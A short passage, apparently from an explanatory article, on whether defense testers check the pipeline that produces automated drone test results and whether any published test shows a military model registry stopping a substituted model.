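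Testers have another reason to examine the pipeline if they rely on it for evidence. A DoW instruction tells the department's operational testers to accept validated results from automated tests, scans and performance monitoring. An intruder who controls the machine that produces those results could make the drone's test report wrong as well. The instruction also requires periodic, independent government tests, in which testers could repeat a few of the checks on a separate machine.

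No published test report appears to describe an attempt to replace a model in a military registry. The Pentagon's operational test office publishes an annual report, but its public summaries give few details of cyber findings, and programs often classify the full results, so testers may have tried this without disclosing it. Without a published report, outsiders have no test evidence on whether a military registry would stop a substituted model.
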